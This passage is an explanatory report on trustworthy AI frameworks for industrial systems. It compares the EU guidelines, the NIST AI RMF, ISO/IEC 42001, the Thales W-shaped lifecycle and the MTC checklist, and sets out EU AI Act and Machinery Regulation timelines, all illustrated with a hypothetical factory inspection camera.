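# Trustworthy AI frameworks in industry, from data preparation to operations

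## What a trustworthy AI framework asks of an industrial system

A trustworthy AI framework sets out the properties that an AI system should have, and the activities and evidence that should secure those properties over the system's life. Governments, standards bodies, companies and academics have all written such frameworks, which differ a good deal in length and authority but usually share a similar structure. Each lists required properties, or dimensions, such as robustness, fairness and accountability, and most give some guidance on achieving them. The more useful ones also describe what an outsider could inspect afterwards. Ahangar, Farhat and Sivanathan (2025), in *AI Trustworthiness in Manufacturing*, name four kinds of evidence that a factory could produce: documentation of the model, bias reports, robustness test results, and clear lines of responsibility for decisions that the AI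 drives.

Trustworthiness differs from trust, since operators can rely on a poor model or ignore a good one. The chapter on trustworthy AI in Lee, Su and colleagues (2026), *2026 Roadmap on Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Smart Manufacturing*, warns of both resistance and overreliance. The frameworks mostly address whether a system deserves to be relied on. Whether operators then rely on it the right amount depends partly on training and workplace culture.

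The discussion from here on uses an invented production line, where a camera inspects 10,000 parts a day and 1% of the parts are defective. A model trained on earlier images accepts or rejects each part. It accepts 2% of the defective parts (escapes) and rejects 1% of the good parts (false rejects).

### Why accuracy was not enough

For a long time developers judged a model mainly by its accuracy, the share of its answers that are right. *Trustworthy AI* (Li, Qi and colleagues, 2021), a survey written at the Chinese online retailer JD.com, explains that a single measurable number turns training into an optimisation problem and lets a company show that its product beats a rival's. As AI spread, problems that accuracy does not measure became obvious. People attacked the systems, misused them, and found that they worked worse for some groups than for others.

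Accuracy is a misleading measure for factory inspection because it counts escapes (defective parts that pass) and false rejects (good parts that fail) equally. An escape may end up in a customer's machine, while a false reject wastes one part and a few minutes of somebody's time. Where defects are rare, a model that accepted every part would still score very well. Brintrup, Baryannis and colleagues (2023), in *Trustworthy, responsible, ethical AI in manufacturing and supply chains*, warn that models trained on such imbalanced data can miss most faults.

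Splitting accuracy into two error rates helps, but both rates still come from a particular set of test images. *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues, 2024) showed how little such rates can guarantee. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do sums but was reading its questioner's body language.) The study used MVTec-AD, a public collection of product images in 15 categories whose training images show no defects. One of the study's models, D2Neighbors, compares a new image pixel by pixel with the defect-free images and computes a score from the squared distance to the closest ones. A high score counts as a defect. On five categories, including bottles, pills and wood, this simple method did surprisingly well.

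Then the team changed how each photograph was resized before it reached the model, replacing a crude method with one that smooths jagged edges. The F1 score, which combines the share of defects found with the share of alarms that are genuine, fell from 0.92 to 0.80, and missed defects rose from 4% to 26%. The images had improved, but part of the model's score for each image had come from fine pixel grain unrelated to defects. Smoothing removed the grain, so these scores dropped and many defective items no longer stood out.

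D2Neighbors is a deliberately simple model and was tested on a benchmark, so the 26% figure is not a forecast for a real production line. But PatchCore, a far more sophisticated detector, also performed noticeably worse after the same change, and there had been no sign of the problem in the original test results.

In one of the illustrative cases that Brintrup and colleagues describe, a machine-tool maker without data scientists uses an automated toolkit to build a model that predicts its factory's energy use. The model reaches over 95% accuracy, and the firm uses its predictions for budgeting. Months later, the accountants notice that the model has vastly underestimated consumption because it was fitted too closely to old data that included too little about how production schedules change. The accuracy figure may have been correct for that data, but nobody had asked who would check the model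 once the schedules changed.

### The dimensions

The usual starting point is the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI*, which the High-Level Expert Group on AI, a body of independent advisers appointed by the Commission, presented in April 2019. The group considers AI trustworthy if it is lawful, ethical and robust. According to the AI Standards Hub's summary, each of these is necessary but not sufficient alone, and all three apply throughout the system's life. The guidelines are not legally binding; legal duties come from legislation such as the EU's AI Act.

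The group set seven requirements under the three headings. The table illustrates these with factory examples, most of which use the hypothetical camera.

| Requirement | What it means | A factory instance |
|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | People can make informed decisions and can oversee the system | A quality engineer can overrule the camera and take it out of use |
| Technical robustness and safety | The system is resilient, secure, accurate and reproducible, and has a fallback | A lamp over the line fails, and parts go to manual inspection until someone replaces it |
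| Privacy and data governance | The organisation protects personal data, controls access and looks after data quality | The camera's view takes in a worker's face, and the plant crops it out before storing the image |
| Transparency | People can trace data and decisions, get explanations that suit them, and know the system's limits | The operator's screen marks the area of the part that led to the rejection |
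| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | The system avoids unfair bias and is accessible to everyone | Voice control for a robot works for women and for workers with regional accents |
| Societal and environmental well-being | Developers consider the effects on society, the environment and future generations | The plant counts the material and energy that it scraps with each false reject |
| Accountability | Someone answers for the system and its results, auditors can examine it, and people harmed have redress | After an escape, records show which model version accepted the part and who approved that version |

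Several of these requirements cover more than one practice. The guidelines describe three forms of human oversight, for example. With a human in the loop, an inspector might confirm each rejection before the part leaves the line. With a human on the loop, the inspector watches the system run and steps in when something looks wrong. A human in command decides whether and when to use the system at all. A plant could formally satisfy the requirement with any of the three, but their costs differ enormously.

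"Technical robustness and safety" covers even more requirements, which engineers usually need to separate. Li and colleagues define robustness as the ability to deal with execution errors, erroneous inputs or unseen data. For the camera, that includes a corrupted image file as well as an unfamiliar shade of metal. They treat generalisation separately, as the ability to learn from limited data and predict correctly on new data, such as when a model trained on one line has to work on the line next to it. Reproducibility means that another team with the same data, code and settings can obtain the same result. A plant needs this when a disk fails and somebody must rebuild the model.

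Explainability and transparency are distinct, although many documents use the terms interchangeably. Explainability concerns how a model reaches a decision. Transparency is the disclosure of information about the whole system, including its purpose, data sources, working conditions and performance. A supplier can be transparent by documenting in detail how it built a camera system, yet still be unable to explain why the model rejected a particular part.

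The lists of principles have become more similar since 2019. Responsible AI UK's *Advancing Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes an emerging consensus on transparency, fairness, accountability, explainability, privacy, human oversight and robustness. That list has no separate entry for safety, which a plant manager would probably put first. Brintrup and colleagues also point to a comparison in which Chinese and Western principles used the same terms with different meanings, so agreement on terms does not guarantee agreement on content.

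### From a list of properties to a sequence of work

Engineers need more specific guidance than a list of seven requirements. The expert group tried to provide it with a self-assessment checklist, the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI), which it tested with volunteers in 2019 and finished in July 2020. SE-ML, a research group that studies software engineering for machine learning, analysed the guidelines and found that they specify no actions for the people who build AI systems. It collected 14 practices to fill that gap.

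Another way to get closer to action is to attach the dimensions to the stages of a system's life. For an industrial system there are seven:

- **Scoping**: the plant decides what the system is for, in which conditions it should work and what could go wrong.
- **Data preparation**: people collect, label, clean and document the data.
- **Algorithm design**: developers choose a type of model and train it.
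- **Testing**: developers and the plant check the system against its requirements before release.
- **Deployment**: engineers install the system and connect it to the line.
- **Operation**: the system runs, while people monitor, maintain and update it.
- **Retirement**: the plant takes the system out of service and decides what happens to its data and records.

Li and colleagues combined the two lists early on. They reviewed several hundred papers and arranged the techniques in a look-up table, with dimensions along one side and five stages along the other. Their "development" stage mostly corresponds to testing in the list above. Their "deployment" includes monitoring a running system, and their "management" covers documentation, audits and cooperation between organisations. Here are four of the dimensions, with some entries left out.

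| Stage | Robustness | Generalisation | Explainability | Transparency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data preparation | Anomaly detection | – | Collecting explanations | Data provenance |
| Algorithm design | Adversarial training, poisoning defence | Classic mechanisms, domain generalisation | Explainable models, post-hoc explanation | – |
| Development | Metamorphic testing, simulation, formal verification | Accuracy on held-out data, simulation | Explainability benchmarks | – |
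| Deployment | Attack monitoring, fallback plan | Data drift monitoring | User interface | User interface |
| Management | Auditing | Auditing | Auditing | Documentation, auditing, incident sharing |

The camera example shows why the robustness column lists work at several stages. During data preparation, anomaly detection finds images that do not belong, such as blurred frames or photographs of an empty conveyor, before they distort the training. During algorithm design, adversarial training adds deliberately altered images so that small changes are less likely to change the model's answer, and poisoning defence protects against training data that an attacker has tampered with.

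In development, metamorphic testing creates new test cases by changing something in old ones that should not affect the result. Li and colleagues cite a team that turned daylight road scenes into rainy ones and reused the original labels to test driving software. For the camera, a tester could darken an image of a scratched part and check that the model still classifies it as scratched. Formal verification tries to prove mathematically that no change below a certain size alters the decision. After deployment, the system monitors for suspicious inputs and switches to a fallback plan, a safe or simpler behaviour, when the model cannot be relied on. Auditors later check whether these steps were carried out.

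None of these steps replaces the others. In the resizing experiment, only the software around the model changed. Careful cleaning of the training data would not have caught the change, and neither would an ordinary test on held-out images, because those images had gone through the old routine. A metamorphic test with a different resizing method would have caught it if a tester had thought of it in advance. Otherwise, only monitoring could catch it, after some defective parts had already gone through.

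The table is now best read as a historical document, because it dates from when GPT-3 was a leading example of a large model and the EU's AI Act was only a proposal. "Industrial" in the paper refers to the AI industry, and the case studies are face recognition, self-driving cars and language software. An entry in a cell means only that researchers have studied a technique. A plant still has to find out how much of the technique is enough and whether it works on metal parts. Work may also be needed where a cell is empty. For example, someone has to record the choices made in algorithm design for the later documentation to be useful. The table also has no stage for deciding whether to use AI at all or for switching it off.

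Li and colleagues also acknowledged that explainability, transparency and accountability seldom had quantitative measures, which made it difficult to compare two systems on them, and that improving one dimension could damage another. They argued that trustworthiness is a continuing routine in which lessons from operation feed back into data and design. Their lifecycle arrangement has lasted, and Brintrup and colleagues later used a lifecycle in the same way to sort 22 illustrative cases from manufacturing and supply chains.

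### What is different about a plant

Much of the early writing on trustworthy AI focused on lending, hiring and facial recognition. Industrial plants use operational technology (OT), the hardware and software that monitor and control physical equipment, so a wrong output can move heavy machinery. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), issued by the US cybersecurity agency CISA and eight partner agencies, representing seven countries in all, therefore reserves the word "safety" for functional safety. This engineering discipline shows that safety functions, such as stopping a press when a hand comes near, fail dangerously no more often than a set limit. In the agencies' judgement, large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT, because they can produce plausible but false information.

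Stopping is expensive too. A chatbot that declines to answer only delays its user briefly, whereas a false alarm can halt a production line. CISA counts unnecessary downtime among the main risks and adds that repeated false alarms distract operators and lead to further human error. Its worked example is a fictional system that should predict generator failures 30 days ahead. Among other requirements, erroneous alarms must be rare and come with enough context for staff to act on them. Someone has to decide for each machine whether it should stop when in doubt, since a rule that is right for a press may be ruinous for an inspection camera.

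The faults that matter are also rare, so there is little data for training or testing a model. Even the records of faults can be misleading. In one case from Brintrup and colleagues, a company asks operators to enter the cause of every stoppage at their workstation. They find the form a nuisance and mostly choose "random stoppage", and almost nobody selects "operator error". A model trained on those labels would have led the company to work on the wrong problem.

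Industrial equipment lasts much longer than most software. Brintrup and colleagues describe a manufacturer whose products stay in service for 20 to 25 years but whose purchasing system is five years old. The earlier records are scattered across spreadsheets, some of them filed by people who have since retired, and an automated supplier rating built on the newer data favours newer suppliers. Old control systems may use communication protocols or data formats that the AI system cannot read, and industrial robots often go without security updates because updating means stopping production. Ahangar and colleagues note that the general frameworks handle old equipment and real-time decisions poorly.

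Over such a span, the industrial process changes. A new supplier, a worn tool or a different coolant can cause distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was built on and the data it receives in use. Engineers call this drift when it arises over time. Models trained on one machine, line or factory also often perform poorly on another, as Lee and colleagues note. In the same roadmap, they point out that people and organisations remain responsible because an AI system cannot be legally accountable, and that in high-consequence manufacturing an insurer or certifier may need convincing as well as the engineers.

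Privacy and fairness can matter in a plant even though most of its data concern machines, because people leave traces in machine data. They generally matter little for a camera that photographs only parts. In one of the cases from Brintrup and colleagues, a team wanted to predict engine wear on a train from metal particles in the oil. The particles sometimes decreased because the engine was leaking and staff kept topping up the oil.

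Other systems monitor workers directly. Brintrup and colleagues give two illustrative examples. In the first, a system checks body movements to confirm that each production step was done correctly, but its developers trained it on men, and it frequently flags women's correct work as wrong. In the second, a company removes gender from the data behind a performance rating but leaves in the shift, although the women at the plant mostly work days. They also describe Amazon's warehouses, based on a 2020 report by the Open Markets Institute, an advocacy group, which drew on whistle-blowers. According to the report, handheld scanners alerted a manager when a worker exceeded 18 minutes of idle time in a shift, including time spent going to the toilet and fetching water.

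## Choosing a framework and seeing what it leaves out

Dozens of published frameworks address these problems, and they differ most in what a company ends up with. A voluntary risk framework produces recorded decisions about risk. The best-known example is the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation, can lead to a certificate. An engineering lifecycle produces test results and other technical evidence about one system. The French research programme Confiance.ai developed such a lifecycle, and a white paper from the French aerospace and defence company Thales, *End-to-End Trustworthy AI Engineering Lifecycle for Critical Systems*, describes a closely related one. The *Trustworthy AI Framework* (2024), from the Manufacturing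 Technology Centre (MTC), a British research centre, is a checklist for a single sector.

| Kind | Example | What it produces | Stages it covers | Whom it suits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary risk framework | NIST AI RMF | Recorded decisions about purpose, risks and responsibilities | All, in general terms | Any organisation, including one that only buys AI |
| Certifiable management system | ISO/IEC 42001 | Company-wide procedures and, after an outside audit, a certificate | All, at the level of the organisation | Suppliers whose customers want outside proof |
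| Engineering lifecycle | Confiance.ai, Thales | Requirements, data records and test results for one system | Scoping to deployment in detail, operation in part, retirement barely | Builders of critical systems |
| Sector checklist | MTC | A list of goals and checks for each stage | All | Manufacturers without specialists in AI governance |

A company can combine these frameworks. A camera supplier might hold the certificate, follow an engineering lifecycle for each product and answer a customer's questions using NIST's terms.

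### Recording decisions about risk

NIST released its framework in January 2023 for voluntary use in any sector. Its characteristics of trustworthy AI resemble the European Commission's seven requirements, although NIST lists safety separately. Most of the practical content is in the *AI RMF Core* (2023), which has four functions called govern, map, measure and manage. Each function breaks down into short statements of outcomes an organisation should reach.

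Govern concerns the whole organisation, including who answers for AI risks, who needs training, and which AI systems the company has. Its outcomes include a contingency process for failures in a supplier's high-risk system and a procedure for decommissioning AI systems safely.

The Map function covers the context of a single system. For the inspection camera, a quality engineer would write down what the camera is for, who uses its output, the limits of what it can recognize and the consequences of its mistakes. About 100 of the 10,000 daily parts are defective, so an escape rate of 2% lets two bad parts through on an average day. With a false reject rate of 1%, the camera also rejects 99 good ones. Managers then decide whether they can accept those error rates. The function ends with a decision on whether to go ahead with the system.

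In the measure function, the team chooses metrics for the risks it has mapped, starting with the most significant, and records any risks it cannot measure. It tests the system in conditions similar to those in which it will be used, and people who did not develop the system should take part in regular assessments. Measure 2.6, the outcome most relevant to a plant, requires that the remaining risk stay within the organisation's tolerance and that the system be able to fail safely, especially when it operates beyond the limits of its knowledge.

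In Manage, the company uses the results to rank the risks, decide which to reduce and which to accept, and assign people and money to the response.

NIST leaves the company to set nearly all the numbers. A plant that tolerates two escapes a day and one that tolerates twenty could both follow the framework faithfully. This is deliberate, since a framework for every sector could hardly set a limit for metal parts. NIST also states that the actions are not a checklist and that organisations may select among the categories. A companion Playbook suggests actions for each outcome, but these are voluntary too. A buyer therefore learns very little from a supplier's claim to follow the NIST AI RMF. The buyer will learn more by asking for the records behind particular outcomes, such as the documented limits of the system's knowledge (Map 2.2) or the conditions in which the supplier tested it (Measure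 2.3).

NIST is also revising version 1.0 of the framework, according to its *AI Risk Management Framework* page. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House instructed NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. The outcomes on workforce diversity are obvious candidates for deletion, and the one on environmental impact may change as well. The instruction doesn't cover testing, monitoring and safe failure, so a plant that organises its records around them now probably won't have to redo much.

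Industrial users have more to gain from a planned "profile", NIST's term for a version of the framework fitted to a particular technology or sector. The institute published one for generative AI in July 2024. In a concept note of 7 April 2026, Sheh and Stanley (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework*, set out the plan for another, on critical infrastructure. It will cover operational technology and industrial control systems, and it will deal with matters that the general framework barely touches:

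- deterministic behaviour, meaning that the same input always gives the same output
- graceful degradation, where a system loses performance gradually and visibly instead of failing all at once
- fail-safe operation
- old equipment and sites that are far apart.

The note's examples include a plant monitoring system that checks for changes taking it outside the conditions in which engineers verified it, and a robot with redundant safety systems and a deterministic controller that brings it to a safe state. The profile is also meant to help operators state their requirements in a form that suppliers can act on, which would be useful to almost any plant that buys AI.

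For now, this is a list of intentions. NIST is recruiting operators and suppliers to comment on the work through its *Concept Note* page. Its topic page *Super intelligence* (2017) still listed the profile as a concept note when it was last updated on 30 September 2026. The page's title follows an executive order of 29 September 2026, under which NIST is adopting the term "super intelligence" in its communications, so anyone searching for its AI guidance may need both terms. Not every factory is critical infrastructure, although the US government counts critical manufacturing, which includes metals, machinery and vehicles, as a critical infrastructure sector.

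### A certificate for the organisation

ISO/IEC 42001 applies to an organisation, and an outside body can certify compliance. The standard has the same structure as ISO 9001, the quality management standard that many factories already use. *AI management standard*, a guide from the Estonian standards body EVS, lists the main parts of ISO/IEC 42001. The organisation examines its situation, and its leaders make commitments. It plans how to deal with risks, provides resources and competent staff, assesses the risks of its AI systems, monitors and audits its performance, and corrects what goes wrong. Annex A contains the controls, Annex B explains how to put them in place, Annex C lists possible objectives and sources of risk, and Annex D covers use in different sectors and alongside other management systems.

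A plant with ISO 9001 already has much of what it needs, such as document control, internal audits and a routine for corrective action. It mainly has to extend that routine to questions that ordinary quality systems don't cover, like where training data came from or who approves a retrained model.

If the supplier of the inspection camera holds a certificate, an auditor has checked that the supplier assesses its AI risks, makes named people responsible for them and follows up on problems. The auditor has not established that this camera catches 98% of defective parts. Even a supplier with an excellent management system could sell a camera that catches 90%, provided it set that target knowingly and handled the complaints properly. The certificate also covers only the scope printed on it, which may be a single department. A buyer should read the scope and ask for the supplier's statement of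 which Annex A controls it applies and why it leaves out the others.

ISO/IEC 42001 is published under several designations, which can cause confusion. *Artificial intelligence management system* (2026), from the British standards body BSI, describes BS EN ISO/IEC 42001:2026, the new European and UK adoption, and confirms that its requirements are the same as the 2023 text's. SIST's *Information technology* (2026) is the Slovenian version of the same European adoption, and the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024) is an identical Indian adoption. A supplier certified to the 2023 edition therefore meets the same requirements as one certified to the 2026 edition. Neither certificate shows whether a product complies with the EU's AI Act, which has a separate quality management standard, EN 18286.

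### Evidence about one system

Engineering lifecycles deal much more directly with the camera itself. Confiance.ai ran from 2021 to 2024 as part of a French state initiative on AI for industry. Its founders included the research institute IRT SystemX and industrial companies such as Thales, Airbus, Renault, Safran and Air Liquide. The programme produced an engineering method, a public website that documents it (the "body of knowledge") and software tools for tasks such as checking data and testing robustness. The European Trustworthy AI Association now maintains them.

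The programme also tried to make trustworthiness measurable. Its researchers divided it into attributes, looked for indicators, evaluation methods or checkpoints for each one, and worked on a way to combine the results. Thales cautions that trustworthiness is not a physical quantity and that the attributes that matter depend on the use. A combined score for the camera might rise because the supplier had improved its documentation, even while the camera let more defective parts through. A plant would do better to keep track of the separate figures.

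Both Confiance.ai and Thales draw their lifecycle as a W. Engineers have long drawn the development of ordinary systems as a V. They break requirements into more and more detailed designs down the left side, then test each level against the requirements it came from up the right side. This fits a trained model badly because much of its behaviour comes from data rather than from a detailed specification. The W therefore has a first V for the model and a second for the software and hardware that will run it. Thales bases its account partly on 2021 guidance from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency.

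Before either V begins, system engineers describe all the foreseeable operating conditions, including rare combinations of them, and analyse the hazards and security threats. Thales remarks that this step "shakes up the habits" of AI researchers, who often start from whatever data they have.

The first V takes place on a development platform, such as a computing cluster or a secure part of a cloud service.

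1. Requirements. Engineers take the part of the system specification that concerns the model and refine it into requirements for the algorithm. For the camera, "keep defective parts out of shipments" might become a limit of 2% on escapes, with a limit of 1% on false rejects so that the model can't meet the first one by rejecting everything.
2. Operating domain. They set out the conditions in which the model should work, the operational design domain (ODD). They approach it from two directions, down from the system's operating conditions and up from an analysis of the data. If the line runs at night and every image dates from the day shift, the two descriptions will disagree, and somebody has to collect more images or narrow the domain.
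3. Data. The team identifies, collects and processes the data against written quality requirements. It may add synthetic images, for example of rare cracks, in which case it has to keep the gap between simulation and reality small.
4. Model design. Developers choose a learning algorithm and a structure for the model, then train and evaluate it repeatedly. They may also shrink it to run faster. Pruning removes parts of the network that contribute little, quantisation stores its numbers less precisely, and distillation trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one.
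5. Validation and verification. In validation, engineers check that the requirements are correct and complete, mostly by reviewing them and tracing each one back to the system level. In verification, they check that the model meets them. This includes simulation, tests on rare cases, robustness tests, an analysis of the model's explanations, and a check that the tests cover the whole operating domain.

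The first V ends with a model that meets all its requirements in the development environment. That model becomes the design specification for the second V, which takes place on the target platform, the hardware the model will run on in operation.

6. Implementation. Engineers decide how to realise the algorithm on that hardware, dividing it into several pieces of software or electronics if necessary, and build them.
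7. Renewed verification. They run the test data from the first V again on the target hardware and add tests that only make sense there. These measure memory use, power consumption, delay and the worst-case execution time, which is the longest that the system can take to produce an answer.

Running the same test data twice is useful because the computer beside the production line may well process images differently from the development cluster. The resizing experiment by Kauffmann and colleagues showed that a change in the software around an unchanged model can make the model miss many more defects. The second run can expose such a change as long as engineers use the raw camera images. If they copy over images that the cluster has already resized, the test will skip the step that changed.

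Timing is another reason. If the camera's line runs around the clock, a part arrives every 8.6 seconds on average. A model that normally takes half a second is fast enough, but if it occasionally takes ten seconds because the computer is running something else, the part may already have passed the reject mechanism. Neither the average speed nor any accuracy figure from the development cluster would have shown this problem.

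Not every system needs all of this. Thales separates simple rule-based systems, including some for predictive maintenance, because existing standards can already deal with them. For example, a plant can use conventional tests for a maintenance alarm that follows a dozen written rules. Hybrid systems, which combine a trained model with written knowledge such as physical equations, require tests of both parts and the interface between them.

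In the white paper, Thales also accepts using AI tools in engineering to draft requirements, generate test cases and write code, but recommends against using AI both to develop requirements and to validate them. If a tool drafts the requirements for the camera, people or a sufficiently different method should check them, because the same blind spot could otherwise affect both steps. This matters more as AI does more of the programming, and Thales considers a standard for qualifying such tools essential.

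#### After the second V

The W ends before the system goes into service, so Thales adds runtime assurance for the period afterwards. This is software that monitors the running system, detects when it has left its operating domain, and triggers a response, which can range from raising an alert to switching to a backup. Thales expects runtime assurance to play a larger part as AI systems become more autonomous and designers can anticipate fewer of the situations those systems will meet.

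Updates are a harder problem. Thales concedes that following the entire W for each update is infeasible because of time and cost. In its main example, an enemy covers its tanks with vegetation overnight, and the detection model has to change quickly. In a factory, metal from a new supplier might be slightly shinier, so the camera begins to reject good parts and the camera supplier retrains the model. Somebody must then decide which of the seven steps to repeat. The white paper has no rule for this. Thales calls for research into incremental qualification, together with the authorities that approve such systems. Until that research produces something usable, a plant will have to agree its own rule with the camera supplier.

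Thales also recommends selling AI as a continuing service, with monitoring and retraining included, instead of as a finished product. That may suit a camera whose surroundings keep changing, but Thales would also profit from this business model. The white paper reports no measured results, and its examples come mostly from defence and aviation, where a long qualification process is normal and customers pay for it. The order of the steps carries over well to a factory, but it is much less clear how much effort each one needs there.

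### Where the guidance is thin

The MTC systematically reviewed more than 40 standards, frameworks, policies and white papers published before January 2024 to find out what existing guidance covers. For each stage of the lifecycle, it checked them against the five principles that the UK government uses for AI regulation and a list of assurance techniques ranging from impact assessments to formal verification.

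Most of the documents mainly cover the middle stages and say little about scoping or retirement. The MTC considers the lack of guidance on scoping a significant gap because many problems in AI development begin with a poorly understood business problem. For example, the energy model described by Brintrup and colleagues might have worked better if somebody had asked at the start how production schedules would change. Contestability, the ability to challenge a decision and have it corrected, was also missing from most stages. The MTC doesn't consider this a failing, since people mostly need contestability once a system is running.

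Coverage of assurance techniques was also uneven. Impact assessments and conformity assessments appeared often, partly because a company can carry them out with little outside help, but bias audits rarely appeared. Bodies that formally certify AI models were hard to find, which the MTC attributes to the difficulty of validating a standard against each industry's particular uses.

Its broadest criticism is that the documents explain what to achieve far more than how to do it, and often do not specify when in the lifecycle to apply a technique. Rolls-Royce had made much the same point in its 2020 Aletheia Framework. The MTC calls Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard a robust foundation but "very high level", and finds that NIST's framework and the European self-assessment list ALTAI need tailoring before a manufacturer can use them. It credits ISO/IEC 42001 with discussing how AI models should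 integrate with other systems, which most of the documents neglect, but sees technical and ethical gaps in it and nothing specific to manufacturing.

These findings call for some caution because the MTC graded the coverage itself, from high to minimal, and doesn't give the number of documents behind each grade, so "poorly explored" could mean three documents or none. It also presents its own checklist as the remedy, which creates an incentive to find gaps. Still, the main findings are plausible. SE-ML reached a similar conclusion about the European guidelines, and the govern function in NIST's framework has only one outcome on decommissioning, with no procedure attached.

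The MTC's checklist follows directly from these complaints. For each lifecycle stage, it lists the goals, how to reach them, the underlying documents, and the assurance techniques that apply. Those credited include staff from Rolls-Royce and AWE, which builds Britain's nuclear warheads. The checklist's main attraction for a manufacturer is that someone has already read and sorted the 40 documents, though it dates from April 2024 and its age is the main drawback.

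### What has improved since

Certification has advanced the most. ISO/IEC 42006 (ISO, 2025) sets rules for the bodies that audit organisations against ISO/IEC 42001, covering the selection of audit teams, the length of audits, follow-up audits, and the suspension or withdrawal of certificates. Buyers can now better judge whether a certificate is credible by asking whether the body that issued it follows this standard. This makes certificates for management systems more dependable, but it doesn't resolve the MTC's complaint, which was about certifying models. A camera can still come without an independent certificate of its performance.

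More guidance is now available on how to test AI systems. *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026), a notice from the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), describes a NIST draft called the TEVV-Athlon Framework, where TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation. The draft offers a four-stage method for building an assessment around an organisation's own objectives instead of relying on a general test. This is the right approach for a plant, since no public benchmark shows the plant's own parts under its own lighting. The comment period ended on 6 October 2026, and the details may still change.

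In July 2026, NIST published draft guidance and templates for public-facing AI documentation, with comments open until mid-September. A supplier could use them to describe a product in a form that customers can compare. Because they are meant for public documentation, they won't replace the internal records that a plant needs after an escape.

Guidance for industrial sites has improved too. The principles that CISA and its partner agencies issued in 2025 deal directly with operational technology, and NIST's infrastructure profile should eventually add to them. Scoping is somewhat better covered than the review suggests, at least for engineers willing to use methods from aviation and defence, because Thales starts by describing the operating conditions and bases everything else on that description.

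Guidance on retiring AI systems has hardly advanced. Thales mentions archiving, retention and disposal of data under governance but gives no further detail. Many industrial products far outlast the cameras that inspected them. If a part fails in its fifteenth year, the manufacturer may want to know which model accepted it and what that model had been tested on. None of these frameworks explains how to keep such a record usable for that long.

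### Matching a framework to the user

A machine builder that sells inspection cameras controls the model, the training data and the hardware, so it can follow the whole W. It can also spread the cost over many customers. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is worth adding when customers ask for one, but it is a poor starting point because a company can spend a year on procedures without learning how its camera performs in bad light.

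The plant that buys the camera usually can't carry out the first V because the supplier keeps the model and data. It can still ask for the outputs: the description of the operating domain, the requirements and the test results from the target hardware. It can also repeat the last step with its own parts before paying the final invoice. NIST's map function is useful for the plant's side of the work because only the plant knows what an escape costs and how many escapes it can accept.

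The full W and certification are probably more than a small firm without AI specialists needs for one camera. The MTC's checklist and a few of NIST's outcomes are a more realistic start. In two or three pages, the firm could record the system's purpose and limits, who is responsible for it and the arrangements for switching it off. This shortcut is acceptable only while mistakes cause nothing worse than financial loss. If the AI component is part of a safety function, even a small firm needs a functional safety specialist.

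| User | Start with | Add | What the user must still supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine builder | The W-shaped lifecycle, with methods and tools from Confiance.ai | ISO/IEC 42001 if customers want a certificate | A rule for which steps to repeat after an update, and a plan for keeping records after retirement |
| Plant buying a system | The map and measure functions of the NIST framework, used as questions to the supplier | The supplier's results from both Vs, and a repeat test on the plant's own parts | Limits for escapes and false rejects, and the defective parts to test them with |
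| Small firm | The MTC checklist, cut down to the system in question | A few NIST outcomes on purpose, limits, responsibility and decommissioning | Outside help with testing, and a functional safety specialist if anyone could get hurt |

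## Finding out which laws and standards bind the system

The frameworks in the previous section are all voluntary. In the EU, most of the binding rules for industrial AI come from two regulations. The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, covers AI systems in general and sets its strictest requirements for "high-risk" ones. The Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), covers the safety of machines, with or without AI.

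An AI system can be high-risk under the AI Act for two reasons. It may be a product, or a safety component of a product, that falls under one of the product laws in the Act's Annex I and needs assessment by an outside body. Or its use may appear in the Act's Annex III, which covers sensitive areas such as employment and critical infrastructure. Confusingly, the Machinery Regulation has its own Annex I, which lists the categories of machinery that need special assessment procedures, and its own Annex III, which contains the safety requirements for machines in general.

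### What changed in 2026

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also called the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended both laws. Articles about it give different adoption dates because it went through several steps. Negotiators reached a deal in May. The European Parliament approved it on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to its press release *AI Act* (2026). The Council followed on 29 June. The regulation is dated 8 July 2026 in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette, which published it on 24 July. It entered into force on 27 July.

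The amendment moved machinery from Section A of the AI Act's Annex I, where the high-risk duties apply directly, to Section B, where only a few of the Act's articles apply and the duties have to come through the product law. The Commission must therefore add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that takes effect unless the Parliament or the Council objects. These requirements must reflect the AI Act's rules on risk management, data, documentation, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and on quality management, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents.

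The new requirements must apply by 2 August 2028. The Parliament and the Council have two months to object and can take two more, so the Commission would have to finish by early April 2028 to be sure of meeting that date. The AI Act's duties for companies that use a high-risk system are not on the list, so the new requirements will probably fall mostly on manufacturers.

The amendment also postponed the high-risk duties themselves, giving this timetable:

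| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The AI Act's first bans, including emotion recognition at work, and a duty concerning staff's AI literacy |
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for uses in the AI Act's Annex III (originally 2 August 2026) |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in Annex I products (originally 2 August 2027), and the latest date for the AI requirements in the Machinery Regulation |

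### Four questions

A plant should answer all four of these questions, even after a "yes", because one system can fall under several rules.

1. Is the system part of a machine? The Machinery Regulation defines a machine as an assembly of linked parts, at least one of which moves, with a drive system other than direct human or animal effort. Presses, robots and conveyors all qualify, while order-forecasting software on an office server does not. Several machines that work as a whole under common control count as one machine, so a camera wired into the line's controls will usually be part of it. The manufacturer then has to cover the AI in the machine's risk assessment. A plant that builds a machine for its own use counts as its manufacturer.

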